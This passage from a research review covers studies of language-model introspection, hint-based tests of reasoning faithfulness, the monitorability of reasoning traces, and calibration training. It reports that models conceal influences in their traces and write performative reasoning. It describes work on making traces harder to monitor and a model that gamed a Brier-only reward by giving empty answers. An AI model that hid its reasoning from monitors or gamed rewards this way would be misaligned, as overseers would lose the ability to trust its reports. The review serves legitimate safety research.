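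Neither model claimed to detect anything in 80 runs without an injection. That figure overstates how discriminating the models are, because an injection can also produce false claims about other things. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had itself. Even at one of the better settings, injections led it to report the feeling of having hands 29% of the time, and to agree in 16.3% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen claimed to detect injected thoughts of its own more often than that, so it still showed some sensitivity to injections after accounting for these false claims.

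If a reliability report worked this way, its warning and its explanation would deserve different amounts of trust. An assistant might correctly warn that something had gone wrong with its answer but mistakenly attribute the problem to the notice period. A manager who checked only the notice period would miss the error.

### The dispute over privileged access

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that none of this yet shows introspection in a strong sense. Under its definition, the model must have privileged access, meaning that its report cannot come from the input alone. The model must also perform second-order computation, meaning that it forms a representation about one of its own representations, such as "my answer was a guess".

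Some earlier studies don't establish that models have privileged access to their own internal states. Ji-An and colleagues showed models example sentences with labels calculated from the models' own activity, and asked them to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that saw only the input words, before any layer had processed them, and these did at least as well as the models. When Singh and colleagues replaced the labels with ones unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than if they had always chosen the more common label. The models may have been learning about the sentences rather than about their own activity.

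Another study found the same thing with conflicting facts. Models had to predict how strongly they favoured a fact they had learned, such as Paris being the capital of France, over a false claim in the prompt, such as Rome being the capital. On one version of the task, Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time, while a classifier that saw only the names "France" and "Rome" was right 57% of the time.

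Concept injection satisfies the privileged access criterion, since the text is the same with and without the injection. But Singh and colleagues question whether detecting an injection requires second-order computation, because a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the amount of activity passed a threshold. Such a rule would detect injections reliably without representing anything about its own state.

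The researchers also added a third kind of trial, in which they left the model's internal activity unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of detecting some injections with very few false alarms, often classified these trials as injections too. When given the option of reporting a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" disproportionately often, while Qwen mostly reported no intervention. The researchers could not run the test on the Claude models because only Anthropic can alter those models' internal activity.

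These results show that the models cannot tell where a disturbance came from. It is less clear whether the results are also evidence against introspection. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor might detect an unusual state without knowing its source. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) go further in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* and count detecting an internal change as introspection if it meets Lindsey's criteria. The dispute is therefore partly about what "introspection" should mean.

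The manager does not need second-order computation. A crude threshold would be valuable if it reliably triggered a warning when the assistant misread a contract, even if it bore little resemblance to self-knowledge. Confusion about the source is a bigger practical problem, because an oddly worded contract might trigger the same warning as a misreading. This confusion may depend partly on how the model was trained. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites models that were trained to detect injected concepts and then detected new ones with high accuracy and no false alarms.

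### Which parts of the network produce the report

Singh and colleagues ask for evidence about the mechanism as well as the answers. Zou and colleagues provided some, using a task that needs no second model to grade the replies. The prompt contains ten labelled words. The researchers inject a concept at one word or at none, and the model must answer with the affected word's label or "none". They read the answer from the first token of the reply, so the model cannot draw on anything it has already written. The table shows results averaged over six ways of labelling the words.

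| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best. False alarms were far more common than in Lindsey's experiment. The size of the disturbance alone does not explain the successes, because the models scored below chance with random patterns of the same size.

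The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible, which are components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They selected 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of each model's total, that influence whether the model reports a change. One or two "router heads" in a later layer influence which position it names. When the researchers copied the gate heads' output from a run with an injection into a run without one, the model reported positions more often. Copying in the other direction suppressed the reports.

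To separate the roles of the gate heads and router heads, the researchers took the gate heads' output from a run with an injection at one word and the router heads' output from a run with an injection at another. The models named the word from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the word from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%. When the gate heads' output came from a run without an injection, supplying the router heads' output did not fully restore reports. A model can therefore contain information about where a change occurred and still answer "none".

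Other work has found similar suppression. Lederman and Mahowald estimated the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" at each layer, in runs where a model denied detecting anything. In the middle layers, this ratio was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in runs without an injection, but it fell towards the end of the network. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) identifies features that promote "no" by default, which the network has to switch off before the model reports an anomaly. A model may therefore report nothing wrong even when its internal activity contains evidence of an anomaly.

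Zou and colleagues also asked why models locate some concepts better than others. The better-located concepts caused only slightly larger changes in the main signal that the gate heads read (1.08 to 1.22 times as large). But those changes matched the heads' queries, which determine what the heads pick up, 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. A large disturbance can still go unreported if these heads do not read that kind of disturbance well.

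All of these models were reacting to artificial changes in their internal state. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence that the mechanism has wider uses, since the components that detect anomalies also helped models report signals arising from their own processing. But those signals were low-level and the models had received extra training, so the result does not show that models can notice an error in an argument.

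### Reports of preferences learned in training

The strongest evidence for self-knowledge comes from experiments without injection. In 2025, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices according to randomly generated weights, then asked the models how much each factor counted. The models reported the weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and they could not have guessed the weights from common sense because the weights were random. Singh and colleagues regard the controls as strong, but note that the models may have been recalling stored knowledge about themselves rather than monitoring a decision as they made it.

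Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used open models to examine how such reports arise. They invented 100 characters, each with a hidden weight for five attributes of some product. One was Gregor Samsa, who has to choose between washing machines that differ in noise, price and so on. A character's score for a product is

*U* = Σ *p*ᵢ × (*x*ᵢ − minimumᵢ) / (maximumᵢ − minimumᵢ),

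where *p*ᵢ is the weight and *x*ᵢ the product's value on attribute *i*. In training the model saw only which product each character preferred. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked it to state the weights, and they compared its statements with the weights implied by its choices.

Qwen3 32B learned to choose well long before it could accurately describe how it chose. After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its stated weights correlated with the implied ones at only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its weights. The smaller Qwen models also learned to choose well, but never learned to report their weights accurately under the same training.

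Atkinson and colleagues suggest that accurate reports depend on where the network stores the preferences. By training step 3,000, this information was five or six layers earlier than at step 1,000. If the components that produce reports lie in the earlier layers, they cannot use information stored after them. Consistent with this, Qwen3 14B reported its preferences much better when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, which forced the preferences into the earlier part of the network.

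They then tried to identify accurate reporters without looking at the reports. They built 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair. For every model, they estimated how much each component contributed to choosing and how much to reporting, then measured how similar the two sets of estimates were. The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, so the accurate reporters relied more on the same components for both tasks.

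The similarity score cannot yet confirm that an individual model reports accurately. The accurate reporters' scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so if they were normally distributed, about one in six accurate reporters would score below the inaccurate reporters' average. Atkinson and colleagues treat a high score as good evidence of an accurate report, and a low score as weak evidence against one. The preferences were also simple, with five weights and a formula the researchers had written.

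More importantly, these reports describe a general tendency. An assistant might correctly report that it gives great weight to notice periods, yet have no information about whether it misread the notice period in a particular contract.

### Disturbances and mistakes

An injected concept is easy to distinguish from normal activity in principle, because it does not fit the text the model is processing, but a mistaken inference may not stand out. If the assistant wrongly takes "thirty days" to mean thirty working days, its ordinary computation has produced that reading, and the steps that follow will fit it. A component that looks for activity that doesn't fit the context may therefore miss the mistake. Some mistakes come with internal signs of conflict or doubt, but such a component would not necessarily respond to them.

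An injected state can influence a model without appearing in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a pattern for pain that changed models' behaviour and could still be read from their activity at the point where the answer forms. A model could be trained to name the state with no errors, but without that training, no method of asking in the study produced more reports than matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

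A similar gap between what the network contains and what the model reports appears when errors occur naturally. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), a philosophical paper, cites an experiment in which a classifier read a model's internal activity at the words of its answer. On one set of questions, the classifier scored 0.85 on a standard measure of how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, while the model's own assessment scored 0.74. The paper warns against assuming that a system is insensitive to an error just because its self-assessment misses it.

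In tests that come somewhat closer to a real mistake, researchers change part of a model's written reasoning and then ask the model whether anyone tampered with it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) describes the detection rates in earlier work as modest and says the form of the question biases models towards answering yes. The altered text also comes from outside the model, so a model might notice that it would not have written those words but not recognise that they are wrong.

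Suppose, generously, that an assistant detected its own errors as often as Opus 4.1 identified injected concepts, and never gave a false alarm. If 10 of its 100 answers about contracts were wrong, it would flag two of them. The 98 unflagged answers would include eight errors, so the lack of a warning would raise the chance that an answer was right only from 90% to about 92%.

A more direct experiment would change the internal signal that such a classifier uses and test whether the model's stated confidence changes with it. Kumaran's steering experiment similarly changed activity linked to confidence, but it measured whether the model abstained, not what confidence it reported.

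## Tests of whether written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

Few people who use an AI system can measure or change its internal activity, but they can often read its reasoning trace, which looks like a record of how it reached the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing traces for both faithfulness and validity. A trace is faithful if it shows how the system reached the answer, and valid if its steps correctly lead to that answer. If the manager's leading question decided the answer, a sound argument from clause 14 is valid but not faithful. If the assistant misreads the notice period and writes the misreading down, the trace may be faithful but is not valid.

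### Planting a hint

The usual test of faithfulness gives the model a reason for its answer that the tester already knows about. Nwadike and colleagues reprint a suitable question from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The task is to name the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The options are (A) appeal to ignorance, which is correct, (B) double negative, (C) equivocation and (D) burden of proof.

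The tester first asks the question plain. Suppose the model answers A. The tester then asks it again in a new session and adds that a Stanford professor of logic believes the answer is D. If the model does not switch to D, the tester sets the case aside. If it does switch, the tester reads the second trace. A trace that defers to the professor acknowledges the hint. A trace that argues for D from the meaning of "burden of proof" and never mentions the professor does not. The score is

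faithfulness rate = switches with an acknowledged hint / all switches to the hinted answer.

If a model switches on 40 questions and acknowledges the hint in 10 of those traces, its rate is 25%.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They found that suggested answers, and patterns in the position of the right option, changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

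*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Five of the six hints were added text, and those five produced 10,276 switches. Young graded the traces in two ways. In the first method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the second, Young accepted any trace with a telltale phrase, such as a mention of what the professor believes, and a panel of three other models judged the rest.

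| Hint | Switches | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, phrases first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
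| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods differ most on the professor's view. Nearly every trace mentioned it, but Claude found that only about half relied on it. A model can mention the view, promise to judge independently and then argue for D anyway. Someone checking the answer might find the mention useful even if the model doesn't admit that the view mattered.

With Claude as judge, the models scored between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Size explained little of the variation, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 81.0% and 56.3%. The rankings depended on the grading method more than Young suggests in calling them stable. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh with Claude as judge and first with the other method.

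The rates also depend on the choice of hints. Almost 60% of the switches came from the last two hints in the table, which are so blatant that models are likely to mention them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in the earlier study, but this does not show that R1 became more faithful, because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The model itself may also have changed. Some switches may have been unrelated to the hint, because Young asked each question without a hint only once, and a model unsure of a hard question may change its answer after any change in the prompt.

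A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93.0% of traces and no final answers. Young describes this as suppression. A simpler explanation is that short replies to multiple-choice questions rarely include any discussion. Either way, a person who sees only the final answer will miss most of these mentions.

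The manager's "we can get out of this, can't we?" is closest to the hint about the professor, since both put social pressure on the model. When the model switched its answer after that hint, Claude judged that 46% of the reasoning traces did not show reliance on it.

### When the model settles on its answer

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models remain undecided for as long as their reasoning traces can suggest. They used nine open-weight models and seven reasoning benchmarks. After each reasoning step, they converted the activity in the model's layers directly into token probabilities, as if each layer were the last. They counted the model as committed once the correct answer had a probability above 30%, and checked whether the trace had stated that answer yet.

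The internal estimate and the text agreed at 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement varied more by task than by model, and ranged from 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on a logic test to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a planning test. In one ProsQA problem, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept writing steps although it had committed to the answer by the first one.

Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into overlapping categories. The largest, 58.0% of the total, consists of steps where the text and the estimate disagreed and the estimate barely changed. The researchers call these steps confabulated and conclude that the model had usually settled on its answer but was still writing as if it were deliberating. The 58.0% is a share of detected mismatches, not of all reasoning text.

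The confabulated category may also include steps where the estimate stays low after the answer appears in the trace, since such an estimate would also disagree with the text and barely change. Only 15% of the confabulated steps showed the separate sign of early commitment, in which the estimate settles on the answer at least two steps before it appears in the text.

An experiment that changed the text gives firmer evidence that many of these steps were not needed to reach the answer. Replacing the text of confabulated steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. In another test, cutting a trace off at a confabulated step gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step, although this could partly be because confabulated steps come later, when the model has done more of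 the reasoning.

The method tracks the probability of the correct answer, so it would not detect when a model had settled early on a wrong one. This limits its use for finding mistakes.

Text that a model writes after it has settled on an answer may still help a reader evaluate that answer. But a long reasoning trace, or one in which the model appears to reconsider many times, is poor evidence that the model was still weighing the alternatives.

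### Which steps made a difference

If only some steps affect the answer, a reader would like to know which ones. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by restarting a model many times from points along its own trace. They define the importance of a step as its advantage:

advantage = P(same final answer, restarting after the step) − P(same final answer, restarting before the step).

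They made 50 restarts at each step and counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than ten percentage points.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences about a possible error that look equally important to a reader. After the first, which was about the setup of the problem, the probability of reaching the model's final answer did not change. After the second, which was about the coordinates of one point and led the model to find a wrong sign, the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

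Du and colleagues then tested whether language models could pick out the consequential steps from the text. Only about 2% of steps were consequential for the small model in the main test. General-purpose models did poorly, so the researchers trained others for the task. The table shows what share of the steps that the trained models ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential. The last column estimates the best possible result, given measurement noise.

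| Final answer | Trained models | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55% to 60% | about 61% |
| Right | 8% to 16% | about 72% |

Wrong answers may have been easier for the trained models because the consequential step was often the one that stated the answer. For right answers, the trained models mostly failed to find the steps that had led to the solution.

This failure is narrower than it may seem, because the test measures whether the text reveals the turning points, not whether a reader can check the reasoning. Even a step the argument needs has no advantage if the model would have produced something equivalent on every restart, so a reader could identify every logically necessary step and still score badly. The readers were also language models, not people, and the traces came from small models solving mathematics problems.

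Du and colleagues applied the same measure to a hint test. They gave a model with 1.7 billion parameters 100 accounts of personal disputes and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the traces had at least one consequential step, compared with 15% when the model was given a hint that the writer was not to blame. The hint had usually fixed the answer before the reasoning began, so even a sentence mentioning the hint did not change the answer.

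The paper draws too strong a conclusion from a related result. When the researchers switched on the model's long reasoning mode, the share of responses with a better than even chance of success from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues conclude that the model had in effect solved more of the problems before it began to write. But the model wrote out the rest of its reasoning in every restart, so a high chance of success at the first step shows only that it could reliably work out the answer. It may still have needed the text to do so.

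### Right answers with invalid steps

Checking whether reasoning is valid is hard in ordinary prose, because someone has to interpret each sentence. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, avoided this problem by using artificial word problems for which a program has a record of every quantity and what it depends on. The program checks whether each step uses the right quantities, defines them before using them and gets the arithmetic right.

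In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. To count a manatee's organs, the model should add the number of glands to the number of another organ. If it uses the number of manatees instead of the number of glands, the program marks the trace invalid even though the total is correct.

The researchers trained a small model, about the size of GPT-2 from 2019, only on valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations, then gave it longer problems.

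| Operations in the problem | Correct answers, of 4,096 | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (hardest in training) | 4,047 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 31.6% |

On the longest problems, 51.2% of the invalid traces that ended in correct answers had sound grammar and arithmetic. A reader could find the mistake only by comparing the trace with the problem. Some of the correct answers were probably luck, since a program that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time. Even so, the model's traces on familiar problems were almost perfect, so a person who judged it by those would have been badly misled about the harder problems.

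Other versions of the experiment show that an invalid trace can still help a model. The researchers scrambled the first part of each training trace, about a fifth of its tokens, and left the rest intact. The model trained on these traces never wrote a valid one, because it reproduced the scrambled opening, but it got 60.1% of the longest problems right. The model trained on clean traces got 58.0%, and one trained to answer without a trace got 17.7%.

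A model trained on traces from unrelated problems still answered 82% of the familiar problems correctly. That result is weaker evidence about the value of traces, because the model without any trace answered 88% correctly.

Training also affected how purposeful the traces looked. After training on traces that calculated only what the question required, the model did the same in 99.9% of its traces for 15-operation problems. The share of traces limited to required calculations was 40% when the training traces calculated everything. A concise trace may therefore reflect the style of the training examples more than a plan for the question.

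Puduppully and colleagues show that a model trained only on valid traces, with no incentive to hide anything, can still write invalid ones when the problems get harder. They do not claim to have measured faithfulness, and results from tiny models on artificial problems cannot give a failure rate for current assistants.

### When the model needs its written steps

Defenders of traces can reasonably reply to much of this evidence that a model has no need to write down its real reasoning when it can answer without doing so, but may have to on harder tasks. Nwadike and colleagues explain that a language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence for each token. If a task needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Du and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by Emmons and colleagues, say that reasoning tends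 to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. Their own measurements fit this, since traces for difficult competition problems almost always had a consequential step, while those for easier problems had one less often.

The argument also helps explain the results of the hint tests. A model can copy a professor's answer or follow a manager's leading question without writing anything down, because neither takes a long calculation. If the assistant has to combine several notice periods and renewal dates, the trace is more likely to contain the calculation that produced the date. It may still omit why the assistant preferred one reading of clause 14 over another.

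Some evidence counts against the reply. Li and colleagues compared accuracy with and without traces in 35 combinations of model and benchmark. Traces tended to help most where the text and the internal estimate agreed least (a correlation of −0.42). This objection is weak, because much of the result was due to one planning benchmark and a rank correlation was not statistically reliable. The scrambled traces are a stronger objection. If a model depends on its trace, it must be using information in the text, but a person may not be able to read that information correctly.

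The reply will also cover fewer tasks as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. This matters for monitorability, which is how well someone can tell what a model is doing, such as whether it is about to cause harm. A monitor does not need a perfectly faithful trace, only one that usually contains the warning signs. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI's researchers examined two indirect measures of monitorability: a model's ability to reason without a trace and its control over what the trace contains. They found that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve that ability, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase that control. They call the measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

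OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, though the evidence comes largely from tests in which the company told the model to avoid detection, and Astra was less likely overall to break safety and security restrictions. The system card for a later version, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the reasoning became still harder to monitor in some tests. Several safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra's own traces than about the architecture it reportedly uses. They feared that other companies would take the technique further and eventually build models whose reasoning nobody can read.

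### Using a trace as a partial record

Written reasoning is worth reading as a partial record of how the model reached its answer, but it cannot prove that the process was sound. The most useful parts are claims that someone can check elsewhere, such as what a particular clause in a document requires. Only experiments with people can show whether explanations help them catch more errors.

If the assistant writes in its trace that the manager seems to want a yes, the manager has good reason to doubt the answer. A trace that doesn't mention this is much weaker evidence that the answer was unaffected, because many traces in the hint tests left out an influence that had changed the answer. The manager can test for the influence by opening a new conversation and asking whether the contract allows an early exit, without the "can't we?". One changed answer could be chance, but if the answer keeps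 changing with the wording over several attempts, the wording is affecting it, even if no trace mentions it.

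## Training experiments that reward accurate self-reports

Ordinary training does not reward a model for describing itself accurately, so the manager has to test the assistant from outside. Researchers have tried adding such a reward, training models to state their confidence accurately and to admit when they broke instructions or took shortcuts.

### One reward for the answer and the confidence

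Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from this reward and call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model writes a reasoning trace, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *y* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

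*y* − (*q* − *y*)².

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The confidence *q* appears only in the last term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. The model therefore does best by reporting its true chance of being right, as under any proper scoring rule, and its average reward is then *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36, and one with a 30% chance gets 0.09.

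The reward needs both parts. The ordinary reward has an expected value of *p*, the probability that the answer is correct, whatever confidence the model states. The Brier part has an expected value of −*p*(1 − *p*) if the model states *p* as its confidence. This is highest when *p* is 0 or 1, so a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets the same Brier reward as a correct answer with 100% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier part alone, it learned to write empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy.

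The logarithmic rule can cause the same failure even when combined with the ordinary reward, because its penalty has no upper limit. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, an honest answer earns *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) on average, which is negative for *p* up to about 65%. A deliberate error with 0% confidence earns exactly zero, which is more than an honest attempt at a hard question earns on average. In a guessing game with five options, a model trained this way gave an invalid answer nearly every time, while one trained with the Brier score guessed right 34.4% of the time. The failure did not appear on ordinary factual questions, where the logarithmic version scored 59.5% and the Brier version 62.1%.

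### Results on familiar and unseen questions

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, which the dataset mixes with irrelevant ones. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They tested it on HotpotQA with both paragraphs present and on six datasets not used in training. For comparison, they trained a second model to predict when the first would be right.

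| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Unseen: right | Unseen: ECE | Unseen: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, with a second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

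After ordinary training, the model's calibration error equaled its error rate on both sets of questions (0.37 and 0.46), as it would if the model reported 100% confidence in every answer. Its confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. RLCR produced much more informative confidence estimates with almost no loss of accuracy and without a second model.

MIT's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* quotes Isha Puri, one of the lead authors, as saying that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for RLCR. Calibration error on HotpotQA fell under ordinary training because the model got more questions right. It rose on the unseen datasets, but the researchers had used different prompts to obtain confidence from the original and trained models. When they used RLCR's prompt, which asks the model to analyse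 its uncertainty first, the ordinarily trained model's error on the unseen datasets was 0.39, about the same as the original model's 0.40. Ordinary training also barely changed this error in two other models, OLMo 2 (0.48 before and after) and Qwen3 (0.28 before, 0.29 after).

RLCR lowered the error to 0.20 in OLMo 2 and 0.17 in Qwen3, so it helped more than one model. Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Without the analysis, Qwen2.5 trained with RLCR still had an error of 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on the unseen datasets.

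MIT also says that RLCR reduced calibration error by up to 90%. That figure is for HotpotQA, where the error fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On the unseen datasets, the error fell by a little over half on average, but results varied widely between datasets.

| Unseen dataset | RLCR: right | ECE, original model | ECE, ordinary reward | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
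| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

RLCR made calibration much worse on CommonsenseQA. Damani and colleagues point out that the ordinarily trained model did well there only because it was always highly confident and the questions were easy. The RLCR model's average confidence must have been at least 61% on CommonsenseQA and at most 46% on SimpleQA, since a larger gap between confidence and accuracy would have produced a larger ECE than the one reported. If it was close to those limits, the model still showed the hard-easy effect despite being trained for calibration, because its confidence differed by only about 15 points between the two datasets while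 its accuracy differed by 79.

The researchers also checked whether the confidence figures were consistent with one another. If a model gives several different answers to a question and only one can be right, its confidence in them should add up to no more than 100%. The total was close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar datasets, though the ordinarily trained model did worse.

Damani and colleagues tried an easier approach, giving the model one point for a right answer, half a point for declining to answer and nothing for an error. The resulting model's calibration error was 0.31 on HotpotQA and 0.35 on the unseen datasets, much worse than RLCR's. This reward trains the model only to judge whether its chance of success is above one half, so it doesn't teach the model to distinguish a 60% chance from a 95% chance.

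One of the paper's examples shows how a user might benefit from RLCR. Two models were asked who won the Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, in 2018. The ordinarily trained model named the wrong person with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also named the wrong person, but gave 25% confidence, with a note that the name was not well known in the field.

Another example shows that the written analysis can miss the actual error. The RLCR model had to count the different films that five friends had watched in various combinations. It failed to remove some duplicates and answered 71 instead of 63. It reported a moderate confidence of 60%, but in its analysis it attributed the doubt to an ambiguous phrase in the question and never mentioned the duplicates, so someone who reread only that phrase would have missed the mistake.

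Damani and colleagues tested whether the analyses contain useful information by training other models to predict from the text whether an answer was right. The analyses helped small predictors, but a predictor with 7 billion parameters did about as well with ordinary traces that lacked the analyses, so a capable model may already be able to find the same clues in the solution.

### Learning accuracy or learning consistency

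RLCR's uneven results leave it unclear what a model learns when its training rewards accurate confidence. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer studied this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), using ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without a reasoning trace, so the researchers could read the probability the model assigned to each option. They used the probability of the correct option as the model's accuracy on that question.

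They then trained a copy of each model to predict this accuracy before answering, using a probe on the model's internal activity to read the prediction. On topics excluded from training, the correlation with accuracy was 0.04 for the original models' written confidence and 0.73 for the trained probes. Part of the improvement may come from using a probe instead of written figures. The trained copies could no longer answer questions, so each was in effect a separate estimator built from the model.

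To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers compared their predictions with a second quantity, output consistency. For *M* options with probabilities *p*ᵢ, it is

consistency = 1 − *H* / ln *M*, where *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Its accuracy is 97% if the favoured option is correct and 1% if it isn't, but its consistency is 0.88 either way, because the formula doesn't depend on which option is correct.

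For one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, the probe's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81) on medical topics outside the model's training, such as ophthalmology. On arithmetic, they correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test was much closer to the training material, since it used easy multiplication and the model had trained on easy addition and harder multiplication.

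Yax and colleagues then tested each trained model on all the subjects. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic, but tracked consistency on science and medicine. The predictions of models trained on science or medicine tracked consistency on every subject. The less similar a question was to the training questions, the more the predictions tended to track consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so similarity explains only part of the variation.

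Consistency tracking developed early in training and carried over to other subjects. On science and medicine, the models later learned how accurate they were on individual training questions, but this did not help with new topics. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, it still tracked consistency and mostly stopped tracking accuracy. The result therefore does not depend on the probe being next to the final layer, where the option probabilities are easy to read.

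Errors like these are expected from an estimator that cannot tell whether the favoured option is correct. Suppose that whenever the model gives an option 97% probability, that option is correct four times out of five. The model's accuracy is then 97% on four questions and about 1% on the fifth. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average, 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 1%, or about 78%, which is 19 points too low for the four questions and 77 points too high for the fifth. Qwen3.5-9B made large overestimates of this kind on medical questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Its predictions there also never fell below 25%, the rate for random guessing, although its accuracy often did. To predict a lower accuracy, it would have needed evidence that its favoured option was wrong, and it could have used that evidence to pick another option.

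An error that a model makes consistently gets the same high confidence as a correct answer. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect such errors itself, since models learn from text that contains mistakes and can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Their experiments support this for quick factual answers. A model that writes out its reasoning may sometimes run into a contradiction. Damani and colleagues did not test whether RLCR teaches accuracy or consistency.

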